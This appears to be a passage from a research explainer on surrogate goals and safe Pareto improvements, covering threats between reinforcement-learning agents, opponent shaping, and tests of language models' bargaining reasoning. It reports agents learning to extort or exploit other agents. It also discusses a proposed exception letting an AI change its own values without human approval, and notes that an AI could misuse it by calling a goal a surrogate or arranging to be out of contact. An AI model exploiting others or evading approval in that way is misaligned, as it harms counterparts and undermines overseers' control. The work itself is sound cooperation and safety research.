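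The representative in this game has the right motivation from the start, but the agenda leaves open how to train a machine learning system to have it. It also leaves open whether agents that train among other agents would learn to punish unfairness at their own expense, as people do, and which decision theory they would end up following. Another of its open questions is whether adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make a system misbehave, would reveal a tendency to make destructive threats.

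### What a reward for the original goal teaches

Suppose the business owner trains his agent by reinforcement learning and rewards it according to his real gains and losses. At first the agent gives in to 60% of threats of either kind. The competitor makes surrogate threats because burning the money costs her 95, while the advertising costs her 100.

The owner loses nothing when the agent refuses a surrogate threat, so training makes refusal more likely. If p is the chance that the agent gives in, the competitor earns 80p − 95(1 − p) per surrogate threat. This is less than the 8 she earns from a default threat when p is below 103/175, or about 58.9%. If the agent refuses just one more surrogate threat in about a hundred, she goes back to advertising, and the owner's average loss rises from 48 to 168.

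To see why training doesn't correct this, let s(p) be the share of her threats that target the surrogate. If the response to default threats stays fixed, the agent's average reward per threat is

J(p) = −80p · s(p) − 168 · (1 − s(p))

and the effect of a small increase in p is

dJ/dp = −80 · s(p) + s′(p) · (168 − 80p)

The first term is the immediate loss from giving in more often, and the second is the gain from drawing more threats towards the surrogate. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the first term, because it treats the other side as a fixed part of the environment. That term is always negative, so the agent learns to refuse.

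This partly answers the agenda's question about decision theory. Once a surrogate threat has arrived, the trained agent, like the causal agent, refuses to pay to save someone else's money. It refuses even if the competitor can read its policy perfectly, because she chooses her threat before the agent takes the action that training adjusts.

Training also changes how the agent responds to default threats. If the competitor always follows through, the agent loses 300 by refusing and 80 by giving in, so it learns to give in every time. No threat is then carried out, and a surrogate goal has no harm to divert. If the competitor is also learning and can back down after a refusal, she learns not to waste 100 on advertising, and the agent learns to refuse. Surrogate goals have most to offer if the 40% refusal rate survives training, which could happen if some threateners bluff and others don't,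 or if the agent later meets threats unlike those in training.

If no threat is carried out during training, the rewards neither favour nor discourage surrogate goals. When threateners always bluff, the agent loses 80 by giving in and nothing by refusing. When the agent always gives in, it loses 80 each time. Neither result depends on what the threat is, so an agent that minds burnt money scores the same as one that doesn't, provided they act alike. Developers who leave executed threats out of training because they seem dangerous would create this problem by accident. They could avoid it by simulating the executed threats, since the harm only has to appear in the reward.

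### When giving in pays

An agent can benefit from giving in to surrogate threats if it faces the same competitor repeatedly. Suppose she makes a threat every round and can tell when the agent refuses a surrogate threat but would have given in to an equivalent default threat. If this happens once, she switches back to default threats permanently.

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor δ, a reward one round away counts δ times as much as one now, a reward two rounds away counts δ² times as much, and so on. Giving in costs the agent 80 now, but it keeps the average loss in each later round at 48 instead of 168. It is therefore worthwhile if

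120 · δ/(1 − δ) > 80

that is, if δ is above 0.4. Designers often choose a discount factor above 0.9, so this looks like an easy condition to meet. But the threshold depends on the details:

| Situation | Giving in pays if δ is above |
|---|---|
| A threat every round, and she detects every such refusal | 0.40 |
| She switches back after any refusal, so the agent must always give in | 0.48 |
| She makes a threat in only 20% of rounds | 0.77 |
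| A threat every round, but she detects one such refusal in ten | 0.87 |
| The agent gives in to every default threat, so it must give in to every surrogate threat too | never |
| Every threat comes from a stranger who doesn't know the agent's record | never |

Even where giving in is the better policy, the agent still has to discover this. The reward for refusing comes at once, while the penalty is spread over many later rounds and mixed with the effects of other events. The agent must also connect the competitor's return to advertising with its own earlier refusal. If she changes her behaviour only between training episodes, and training scores each episode separately, no discount factor is high enough to make the penalty count.

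An agent that does learn to give in may have learned something narrow, such as that one competitor retaliates. It could still refuse a surrogate threat from someone it will never meet again.

### Learning how the other side learns

Opponent shaping tries to supply the missing second term. The agent learns while taking account of how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with the other agent's parameters θ₂ held fixed. LOLA instead raises

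V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇V₂)

where η∇V₂ is the step the other agent is about to take to improve its own reward V₂. The size and direction of this step depend on θ₁, so the agent can look for behaviour that leads the other to learn something useful to it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary learners end up cheating each other, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat: they cooperated, and answered cheating with cheating.

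Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that LOLA looks only one step ahead and requires knowledge of how the other agent learns. It also relies on noisy second-order calculations. Later methods avoid these problems by letting the shaping agent play through many of its opponent's updates and rewarding it for the whole sequence.

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial, using its total reward. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

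| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hares is safer. The shaper got its partner to hunt the stag, and both gained. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper gained at its opponent's expense by cooperating enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then gradually stopping. These results come from five runs with one small model (ten for the pairs of ordinary learners in Chicken and the Stag Hunt), and the agents could choose only between fixed moves. The shaper also saw a summary of past play, but the experimenters checked that the summary wasn't enough by itself to produce the effect.

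Of the three games, Chicken most closely resembles a threat. When two ordinary learners played each other, they settled into a pattern where one swerved, but which one varied between runs. The shaper learned early to drive straight, and its opponent learned to swerve every time.

A target trained in this way might learn to refuse all threats until the threatener stopped making them, which would eventually serve it better than a surrogate goal. But if the threatener took 20 refused default threats to learn to stop, the target would lose 6,000 in the meantime. With a surrogate goal, it would lose 4,800 over 100 threats, so refusal would be better only if the target cared about a longer future. Opponent shaping can therefore make it possible for an agent to learn a surrogate goal, but the agent may learn to refuse threats instead.

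Another method, Advantage Alignment, teaches agents to reciprocate. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than its average result in that situation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used the method to train language models. Where ordinary reinforcement learning would use only the agent's own advantage A¹, it uses

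A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ

Here A² is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor, β sets the strength of the effect, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. Suppose β is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and an action has an advantage of 2 for the agent and 5 for the other agent. If the agent's only earlier advantage was +10, one step ago, the total is 2 + 4.05 = 6.05, and training makes the action more likely. If it was −10, the total is −2.05, and training makes the action less likely. The agent learns to help the other agent after being treated well and to withhold that help after being treated badly.

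Piche and colleagues first trained several open-source models with ordinary reinforcement learning on three games, and all of them became greedy. In one of the games, each player privately knows how much it values some coins, exchanges messages with the other player and then proposes a split. Advantage Alignment produced higher joint payoffs, and its agents resisted exploitation even by an opponent that kept training against them. The method needs access to both sides' rewards during training, but not afterwards. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to more than two agents by summing the same term over all the other agents.

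Nobody seems to have applied Advantage Alignment to surrogate threats. It might help, because a round goes better for the agent when the competitor threatens only to burn money than when she threatens to advertise. The formula could then favour giving in to her afterwards, as a reward for choosing the harmless threat. But nothing in the formula would make the agent respond to surrogate threats as it does to default ones, and if it gave in to surrogate threats too rarely, the competitor would go back to default threats.

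### Extortion and failed bargains between learners

Using threats to influence learning agents is an old idea. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper from the 1990s, proposed that designers use threats and punishment by the agents they control to influence agents they don't. In more recent experiments, agents learned to extort without anyone designing them to.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with fixed rules. Each fixed opponent had one probability of cooperating in the first round and another after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents had to work out during the game which type of opponent they were facing.

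To study the process in stages, the experimenters first trained an agent only against fixed opponents, and it learned to adapt to whoever it was playing. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it into cooperating on unfair terms. When they trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained on the full mixture of opponents from the start also ended up cooperating, whether they used an ordinary model-free algorithm or a model-based one. The agents ended up cheating each other instead if the experimenters removed the fixed opponents or told each agent whom it was facing.

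*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) gives a more exact description of the learned extortion. The agents' policies were close to "zero-determinant" strategies, with which a player can enforce the relation

own payoff − P = χ · (other's payoff − P)

where P is the payoff from mutual cheating and χ is greater than 1. If P is 1 and χ is 3, an opponent that raises its own payoff to 1.5 raises the extorter's to 2.5. The opponent gains by cooperating, but the extorter gains three times as much.

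These experiments make it more plausible that trained agents will face coercion from other trained agents. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back on such experiments, researchers hadn't expected model-free methods to produce such complex strategies. It would therefore be rash to rule out something like a surrogate goal appearing in the same way. But the extorters in these games could only withhold cooperation, and had no harmless substitute to threaten instead. The peaceful result of mutual extortion may not carry over either. In the running example, a threatener that always follows through and a target that always refuses keep losing 100 and 300 respectively.

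Agents that learn to bargain can also learn to accept conflict. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one neural network made offers and another decided whether to accept them. At first the second network accepted any offer that gave it something, so the first kept most of the value. Agents that sometimes chose the conflict outcome, which was bad for both sides, forced fairer counter-offers. The study calls these threats of conflict non-credible, because a perfectly rational agent wouldn't carry them out, and compares them to the rejection of low offers in evolutionary models. This is some evidence that training among other agents can produce the costly punishment that the 2020 agenda asked about. If such habits persist, some threats will be refused and lead to harm that a surrogate goal could protect against.

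Agents from different developers may have particular trouble reaching agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk compared LOLA agents that had trained together with LOLA agents from separate training runs. The separately trained agents still cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they often failed to coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each agent had learned a convention that worked with its own training partner, but the conventions didn't match, and both agents did worse than they could have. A target and a threatener from different companies could similarly have learned incompatible rules about who gives way. A surrogate goal might fail for the same reason if they had also learned different conventions about harmless threats.

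In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), reinforcement learners could choose whether to let a mediator act for them. This resembles learning to accept a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), because the Pareto Mediator is designed to help those who delegate without making any of them worse off. In randomly generated games with two players and two actions each, a mediator that punishes those who don't delegate could achieve total payoffs as high as the Pareto Mediator's. The punishing mediator did worse as the number of players or actions grew, and very few agents used it in games with many actions. These results suggest that learners may come to accept a well-designed improvement, but the mediator was provided for them. An agent with a surrogate goal has to create the harmless option itself and get the threatener to use it.

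### Letting an outer loop choose the reward

A designer could leave the agent's learning as it is and search for a reward that makes the other side behave better. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who hand a repeated game over to learning software and tell it what they want. The software minimises regret, so in the long run it does about as well as the best single action would have done against the same opponents. Users can often do better by lying to their own agents about their interests than by describing them truthfully.

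In one example, two firms each have production costs of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If both report their true costs to their software agents, each earns 1/36. If only one reports costs of 3/8, its agent produces more, the rival's agent learns to produce less, and the first firm earns 1/32. When both firms choose their best false reports, each reports costs of 2/5 and earns only 1/50. Owners who pay their managers for sales can end up worse off in the same way. But in another of the games, strategic false reports leave both users better off than honest ones.

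The agents in these examples don't need to read each other's instructions, because they adapt to how the others behave. A threatener could likewise learn from experience that surrogate threats work, but this might take a very long time. In the running example, she earns 10 on average from a surrogate threat and 8 from a default one, while individual results range from a loss of about 100 to a gain of 80. If she learned only from her own results, she would need roughly 15,000 threats of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error. If burning the money cost her only 60, about 200 of each would be enough, but threats would then be three times as profitable as before. The slowness of learning from experience is a good reason to make the reward weights visible.

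To find such weights automatically, a designer could run one learning process inside another:

1. Choose how heavily the agent's reward should penalise a surrogate threat that a competitor carries out.
2. Train the agent with that reward.
3. Show the weights to the competitors, and let them learn which threats to make.
4. Score the result by the owner's real losses, then adjust the weights and repeat.

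*The Good Shepherd* (2022) used a similar inner and outer loop. Its outer agent trained on how a participant's behaviour changed over the whole course of learning, then stayed fixed while new participants learned to respond to it. It did about as well as the best alternative strategy in every game tested except the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it did much better. None of the games involved a surrogate goal.

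The search could be difficult when the weights affect the score only near a threshold. Suppose raising the penalty from zero to its full value steadily raises the agent's concession rate from 0 to 60%. The owner's average loss stays at 168 until the rate passes 58.9%, then drops to about 47. Small changes to a low penalty don't change the score, so the outer loop gets no signal about whether to raise or lower it. Training against competitors with different costs would help, because some would switch to the surrogate at lower penalties than others.

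If the outer loop can also change the response to default threats, it may converge on visibly refusing every threat. That policy does best if nearly all the competitors in training check before threatening, so the designer's choice of threateners would determine much of the result.

### Writing the surrogate goal into the reward

The designer can also specify the surrogate goal directly. If r is the owner's real gain or loss, the agent's reward becomes

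r′ = r − h(c)

whenever it refuses a threat and the competitor burns c dollars as a result. The penalty h(c) is the harm that a default threat costing c would have done, and in all other cases r′ is the same as r. In the running example h(100) is 300, so the agent faces the same choice as it does with the advertising threat. This removes the basic conflict between the surrogate goal and the reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning could then in principle produce the behaviour.

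Work by Garcia Segura and colleagues suggests that the exact reward matters, even between rewards that seem equally cooperative. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation became its best outcome. The shaper then taught an ordinary, self-interested learner to cooperate, which raised the learner's average payoff from 1.00 to 2.86. They also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but this changed the equilibrium so that the shaper cooperates and the other player cheats.

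For a surrogate goal, the designer has to calibrate the reward so that the agent gives in to both kinds of threat equally often. With a cost of 95 for the surrogate threat, the competitor goes back to default threats if the agent gives in less than 58.9% of the time. If it gives in 65% of the time, her average profit rises to 18.75, more than twice what she earned before, and this invites more threats. The designer also needs a good estimate of h(c) for threats of every size. Even a perfect formula doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, because an agent that has seen thousands of advertising threats and only a few money-burning ones may not have learned to treat them alike.

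The agent also has to recognise surrogate threats. In a simulation the designer knows which events are threats and can apply the penalty correctly, but after training the agent must identify threats from what it observes. If it overlooks 5% of surrogate threats and refuses them as nonsense, its concession rate falls from 60% to 57%. The competitor's average profit falls to 4.75, so she goes back to advertising. With these costs, the agent must recognise at least 98% of surrogate threats. It may also mistake an ordinary business offer for a surrogate threat and make concessions to the person offering it.

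A surrogate goal can most easily cause harm outside threats when its penalty is defined too simply. If the agent loses 300 whenever anyone burns $100, it should be willing to spend almost 300 of its owner's resources to stop an artist from burning $100. Spending that much in 8% of encounters would cancel the surrogate goal's average saving of 24 per encounter. Training should therefore include many cases in which money is burned for reasons unrelated to threats and the agent gets no penalty.

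A developer can also undo the training when choosing which version of a system to release. Companies commonly train several versions and release the one that performs best in tests. If the tests include a fixed set of surrogate threats and measure the owner's real losses, the version that never gives in to those threats will get the best score. To avoid this, developers would have to choose between versions using r′, or test each one against competitors who can change their threats in response.

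Adversarial training could help find errors, depending on how the adversary is rewarded. An adversary rewarded for harming the owner will make default threats and gains nothing from trying surrogate ones. If its reward is instead what a competitor would earn, concessions minus costs, it will look for surrogate threats that the agent gives in to too readily. To catch the opposite error, where the agent resists surrogate threats too much, the developer has to check whether the adversary still prefers default threats.

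No published experiment appears to have trained a surrogate goal by reinforcement learning. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they knew of no earlier experimental work on surrogate goals or SPIs, and their own experiments used prompting and supervised fine-tuning. A reinforcement learning experiment would need threateners that keep learning, because an experiment with a fixed supply of surrogate threats can't test whether threateners would choose to make them.

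## Whether AI systems would find surrogate goals without help

When a developer prompts or fine-tunes a model to treat burnt money as a serious loss, the developer supplies the idea. To adopt a surrogate goal unaided, an AI system would have to think of one while working on something else and be free to make the change. Researchers have barely begun to test whether AI systems would do this, so the evidence is mostly expert opinion and studies of related reasoning.

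### What researchers expect

DiGiovanni expects AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe to use SPIs by default, but he calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely" and gives no probability. His organisation exists partly to promote such ideas, so his admission that AIs will probably use them anyway is more believable than the same claim from a sceptic. The forecast covers every kind of SPI, including simulated conflict, so the chance that an AI will adopt a surrogate goal in particular can't be higher and may be much lower.

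A few modest doubts can turn "almost certain" into "likely". Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 95% chance that an advanced AI understands the idea when it needs it. If it does, suppose there is a 90% chance of each of three further conditions: the AI can still change its goals, the other side goes along, and all this happens before the first serious conflict. The chance that all four conditions hold is then about 69%. DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld and Sauerberg with the worry about timing, which applies even if nothing prevents the AI from using an SPI later.

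One reader of the agenda objected that powerful AIs would presumably figure out ideas like surrogate goals for themselves. Oesterheld and Yudkowsky each arrived at a version of the idea independently, which gives the objection some support. A language model may find this even easier, because its training text could include Baumann's post.

But both men were looking for protection against terrible outcomes, while an AI that is already negotiating may only be trying to get a better deal.

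Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped judge the prize that Baumann's post won, said in an interview that surrogate goals had first seemed crazy to him but that he had since become "significantly more enthusiastic" (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*). He was still unsure whether the idea worked, and he thought it would make less difference than keeping people out of situations where they threaten each other. He put the risk of significant harm from carried-out threats at around 1%, but called that estimate unstable.

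He found a variant that works like a bounty more plausible. The threatener shows that she could have made a dangerous threat and that it would have worked. The target then gives her a slightly better outcome than the threat would have, and she never makes the threat. In the business example, a default threat earns the competitor 8 on average and costs the owner 168. If he paid her 9 instead, both would be better off. Even if he had to pay in every encounter, he would lose 9 each time, compared with an average of 33.6 when threats occur in 20% of encounters.

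The bounty has problems too. The competitor must prove what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, and she may demand more than 9 because she knows how much the owner stands to lose. People might also acquire the means to make threats just to collect the bounty. Christiano called the question "incredibly complicated" and didn't predict whether AI systems would come up with either version themselves, but his first reaction suggests that a capable reasoner who considers surrogate goals only briefly could dismiss them.

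### The Center's tests of current models

In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk began testing language models for behaviour and reasoning that could rule out SPIs. The table applies the agenda's failure types to the business example.

| Type of failure | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Endorsing a commitment that rules out an SPI | The owner asks for a permanent rule to ignore every threat that wouldn't hurt the business, and the model writes it without comment |
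| Failing to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable | The owner asks how to limit the damage from threats that his agent refuses, and the model never mentions a harmless substitute |
| Misunderstanding what an SPI is | After reading a definition, the model claims that a surrogate goal works by making the agent refuse more often |
| Confused reasoning about incentives | The model rejects a surrogate goal because the competitor would lose money by using it, when she would in fact gain slightly |
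| Overconfidence | The model treats it as settled that everyone would join an SPI that benefits them |
| Failing to deliberate | The model has a week and a library of relevant research, but fixes a bargaining policy in its first reply |

Only some of these tests are evidence of what a model would do unprompted. To test whether a model understands SPIs, the researcher first has to explain them. The tests of whether a model fails to suggest an SPI or fails to deliberate are more informative, provided the prompt doesn't reveal the answer.

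Researchers also have to be careful about what they count as a mistake, because some agents have good reasons not to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center therefore concentrates on unambiguous failures. It also worries that trying to change how models bargain more broadly could have large, harmful side effects.

A good test of unaided discovery would probably use pairs of cases that differ in whether the competitor can inspect the owner's agent before choosing a threat. A model that recommends a surrogate goal in both cases has recognised a familiar topic without working out whether it applies. Giving in to a money-burning threat would not be enough to pass either, since a model might do that just because it is agreeable.

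The Center planned to start with conversations, then have language models negotiate through subagents, and eventually use richer settings such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The agenda gives one preliminary example of a failure. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), its researchers have since posted a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow for such tests, the next steps, and DiGiovanni's rough sense of what counts as unambiguously bad. This work does not appear to have produced a failure rate yet, and the Center attributes its slow progress to "very limited capacity".

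Discouragingly, the agenda reports that the Center's researchers have "anecdotally" found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context. These researchers know the subject well and use the models in their work, but their observation isn't from an experiment, and the agenda doesn't identify the models or the tasks. The tasks may also have been harder than coming up with a surrogate goal. A model that is bad at finding errors in a proof about program games could still suggest a surrogate goal to a business owner who needs one. DiGiovanni adds that models do help with some conceptual tasks, and that the range of these tasks might grow quickly.

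The Center is building a benchmark that could replace these impressions with measurements. Its tasks would include separating valid objections from superficially plausible ones, and finding where a document confuses different ideas of what an agent would have done without SPIs. Models would also have to reproduce unpublished results, which are especially useful because models can't have memorised the answers. The Center plans to keep the benchmark internal for now, partly because AI companies could otherwise train on it to improve general conceptual reasoning, which also has dangerous uses. Keeping it internal may make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

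### How models reason about being predicted

A surrogate goal depends on someone else's prediction of how the agent will behave, so studies of how models handle predictors provide some indirect evidence. The standard puzzle is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor presents two boxes. The first visibly holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A causal agent takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already inside. An updateless agent takes only the second, because players with that policy find the million there.

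*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* describes an informal test in which the major language models of early 2026 chose one box in Newcomb's problem. They also chose to smoke in a puzzle where a gene causes both smoking and disease, but smoking itself is harmless. A causal agent would also smoke, but would take both boxes. An agent that picks the action that would be the best news would take one box, but wouldn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign that it had the gene. The models' answers fit an updateless agent better than either of these.

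This is mildly encouraging, since an updateless agent can protect itself from threats without changing its goals. But Newcomb's problem is famous, so the models may have learned the popular answer from discussions of it. Newcomb's problem also differs from a surrogate threat because the player can't see whether the million is there, whereas the agent already knows which threat the competitor has chosen when she threatens to burn money. A version with two transparent boxes would be a closer comparison, because the player sees the million and still has to leave the $1,000 behind.

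*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of whether signs of similarity make models cooperate, includes a multiple-choice question about whether a player in the transparent version should put on a sleep mask before entering the room. A mask could help someone who would take one box without seeing the million but both after seeing it. Another question is about what an agent should do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself.

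The study labels the sleep mask question a test of capability and the question about copies a test of attitude. This distinction matters for surrogate goals because a model may be able to work out exactly what each decision theory recommends and still favor the causal one. It could then explain why an updateless agent would give in to a money-burning threat, but refuse to give in when it received one. Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. Two models that answered these questions at random would agree on about 34.1% of them, so a match rate of 40% would be weak evidence that a threatener's model and a target's model reason alike.

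Training can change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Kimi, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to favour causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning in games against its twin. This may be surprising, since twins tend to make the same choice and both do better if they cooperate. It could have happened because ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player's behaviour as fixed. The post recommends measuring the effect in more realistic settings and researching ways to counter it. If the effect is common, a model could learn updateless answers from text and partly lose them in later training.

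### Whether a causal agent would correct itself

A capable agent that uses causal decision theory can see that its way of making decisions will sometimes cost it money. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) examines what such an agent would do if it could rewrite itself. It would rewrite itself at time t to do well on problems like Newcomb's that begin after t. It wouldn't improve its response to predictions that others had already made, because the change can't affect them.

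Suppose the owner's agent rewrites itself in June. A competitor who inspects it in July finds that it now treats surrogate threats like default ones, so she can safely threaten to burn money. Another competitor copied the agent in May and used the copy to predict what the agent would do after June. Nothing the agent does in June can change her prediction, so it sees no benefit in conceding to her surrogate threats. If she understands this, she will threaten advertising instead. A more intelligent causal agent would reach the same conclusion, because it would evaluate the proposed fix using the same rule that caused the problem.

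DiGiovanni, citing Cooper and colleagues, treats attitudes to decision theory as generally not self-correcting. He asks whether future AIs' willingness to use SPIs could therefore depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and their builders. Favoring causal decision theory probably wouldn't stop an agent from adopting surrogate goals. Most threateners could inspect the agent again after it had changed, so the agent would mainly need to adopt them early.

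### Early choices that rule out an SPI

An AI may understand surrogate goals perfectly but be too late to use one. DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways this could happen. In incentive lock-out, everyone can still use an SPI, but an earlier choice has given someone a reason not to. In implementation lock-out, an earlier choice leaves an AI unable to use one.

As an example of incentive lock-out, suppose the owner's developers know that his agent will later get a surrogate goal. Refused threats will then do no harm, so they plan to train the agent to refuse 43% of threats of both kinds instead of 40%. Burning money costs the competitor 95 and advertising costs her 100. She would still prefer to burn money, but each threat would bring her only

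0.57 × 80 − 0.43 × 95 = 4.75

on average, compared with 8 before anyone thought of a surrogate goal. If she foresees this, she has a reason to commit publicly to ignoring surrogates and threatening only advertising. The developers then have no reason to make the agent tougher, so she keeps her 8, and the owner still loses 168 per threat. He could avoid the problem by adopting the surrogate goal before anyone sets the agent's bargaining policy.

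Waiting can also cause incentive lock-out. DiGiovanni suggests that it may be harder to make an SPI attractive when one side moves first. If so, a party that waits for others to commit before committing itself could lose the chance of an SPI.

A commitment that is too crude can cause implementation lock-out. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, each of two AIs can bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may commit before either finds out, and their demands then add up to 120%. They could have told their successors to keep the demands but use a less destructive form of conflict if the other side had a matching instruction. They can't add this once the successors are bound to simpler instructions.

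Sensible safety rules can have the same effect. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, so that it doesn't drift from what they intended. The rule works well as long as someone is there to approve changes. Then a war between AIs wipes out humanity. The surviving AI faces further threats and sees that a surrogate goal would make them less harmful, but nobody is left to approve the change. A less extreme case would be a threat that expires in ten minutes when approval takes a day.

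He proposes an exception for cases where the AI is adopting a surrogate goal and can't check in with humans. He thinks this would add minimal risk, but the exception relies on the AI to judge both conditions honestly. An AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could call the new goal a surrogate or arrange to be out of contact. Developers could reduce this danger by approving a specific surrogate goal in advance, so the AI wouldn't need to design one during a crisis.

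An agent that is banned from changing its values can still follow a concession-equivalent policy. But a causal agent wouldn't keep to that policy unless it could bind itself beforehand, so the ban would do the most damage to the kind of agent that reinforcement learning seems to favour.

The Center plans to collect scenarios like these and turn them into a checklist of simple warning signs for AIs and the people who oversee them. DiGiovanni acknowledges that a checklist may be the wrong tool. If most of the danger comes from a race to commit first, a party that stops to consult a checklist may fall behind. Telling AIs and their overseers that SPIs exist might be enough if most of the danger comes from ignorance.

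### What greater capability would change

More capable systems should be better at predicting how others will respond to them, and the basic argument for a surrogate goal is short. An AI that could do original research in game theory would very likely be able to follow it. It is less clear whether the AI would think to apply it at the right time. DiGiovanni considers it unclear whether ordinary progress in AI will lead to careful reasoning about new ways to bargain. One reason for doubt is that such reasoning is hard to check quickly. Developers can reward a model for a program that runs or a proof that a computer verifies, but they have no comparable test for a good bargaining policy.

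The order in which AIs gain abilities may also matter more than how capable they eventually become. Fairly simple software can bind a subagent to a fixed demand, but it takes careful thought to see why the demand should include an exception. An AI could therefore gain the power to make a disastrous commitment before it is wise enough to avoid one, and people may make such commitments on its behalf even earlier. This is probably the best reply to readers who expect powerful AIs to work everything out, because those AIs may well do so and still inherit commitments from systems and people who didn't.

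It also makes tests on current models more relevant. They are weak evidence of what a far more capable system would think of, and DiGiovanni himself says it is unclear how well the results will transfer. But they are better evidence of what today's models or their near successors would do if asked to draft a binding negotiating policy.

Even for that purpose, the tests need to be large. DiGiovanni thinks unambiguous failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. If a model fails on 1% of such prompts, a researcher needs about 300 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Such a low rate could still matter because some commitments are irreversible. If AIs made 200 irreversible commitments, each with an independent 0.5% chance of ruling out an SPI, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

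The Center also wants to find out whether simple measures, such as giving a model good material about SPIs, improve its behaviour. If a few pages of explanation are enough, the model failed mainly because it lacked information, and a developer could add similar material to its training data. The Center's experience so far suggests that explanation alone often doesn't help enough with research questions, but a model may need to understand much less to make bargaining decisions.
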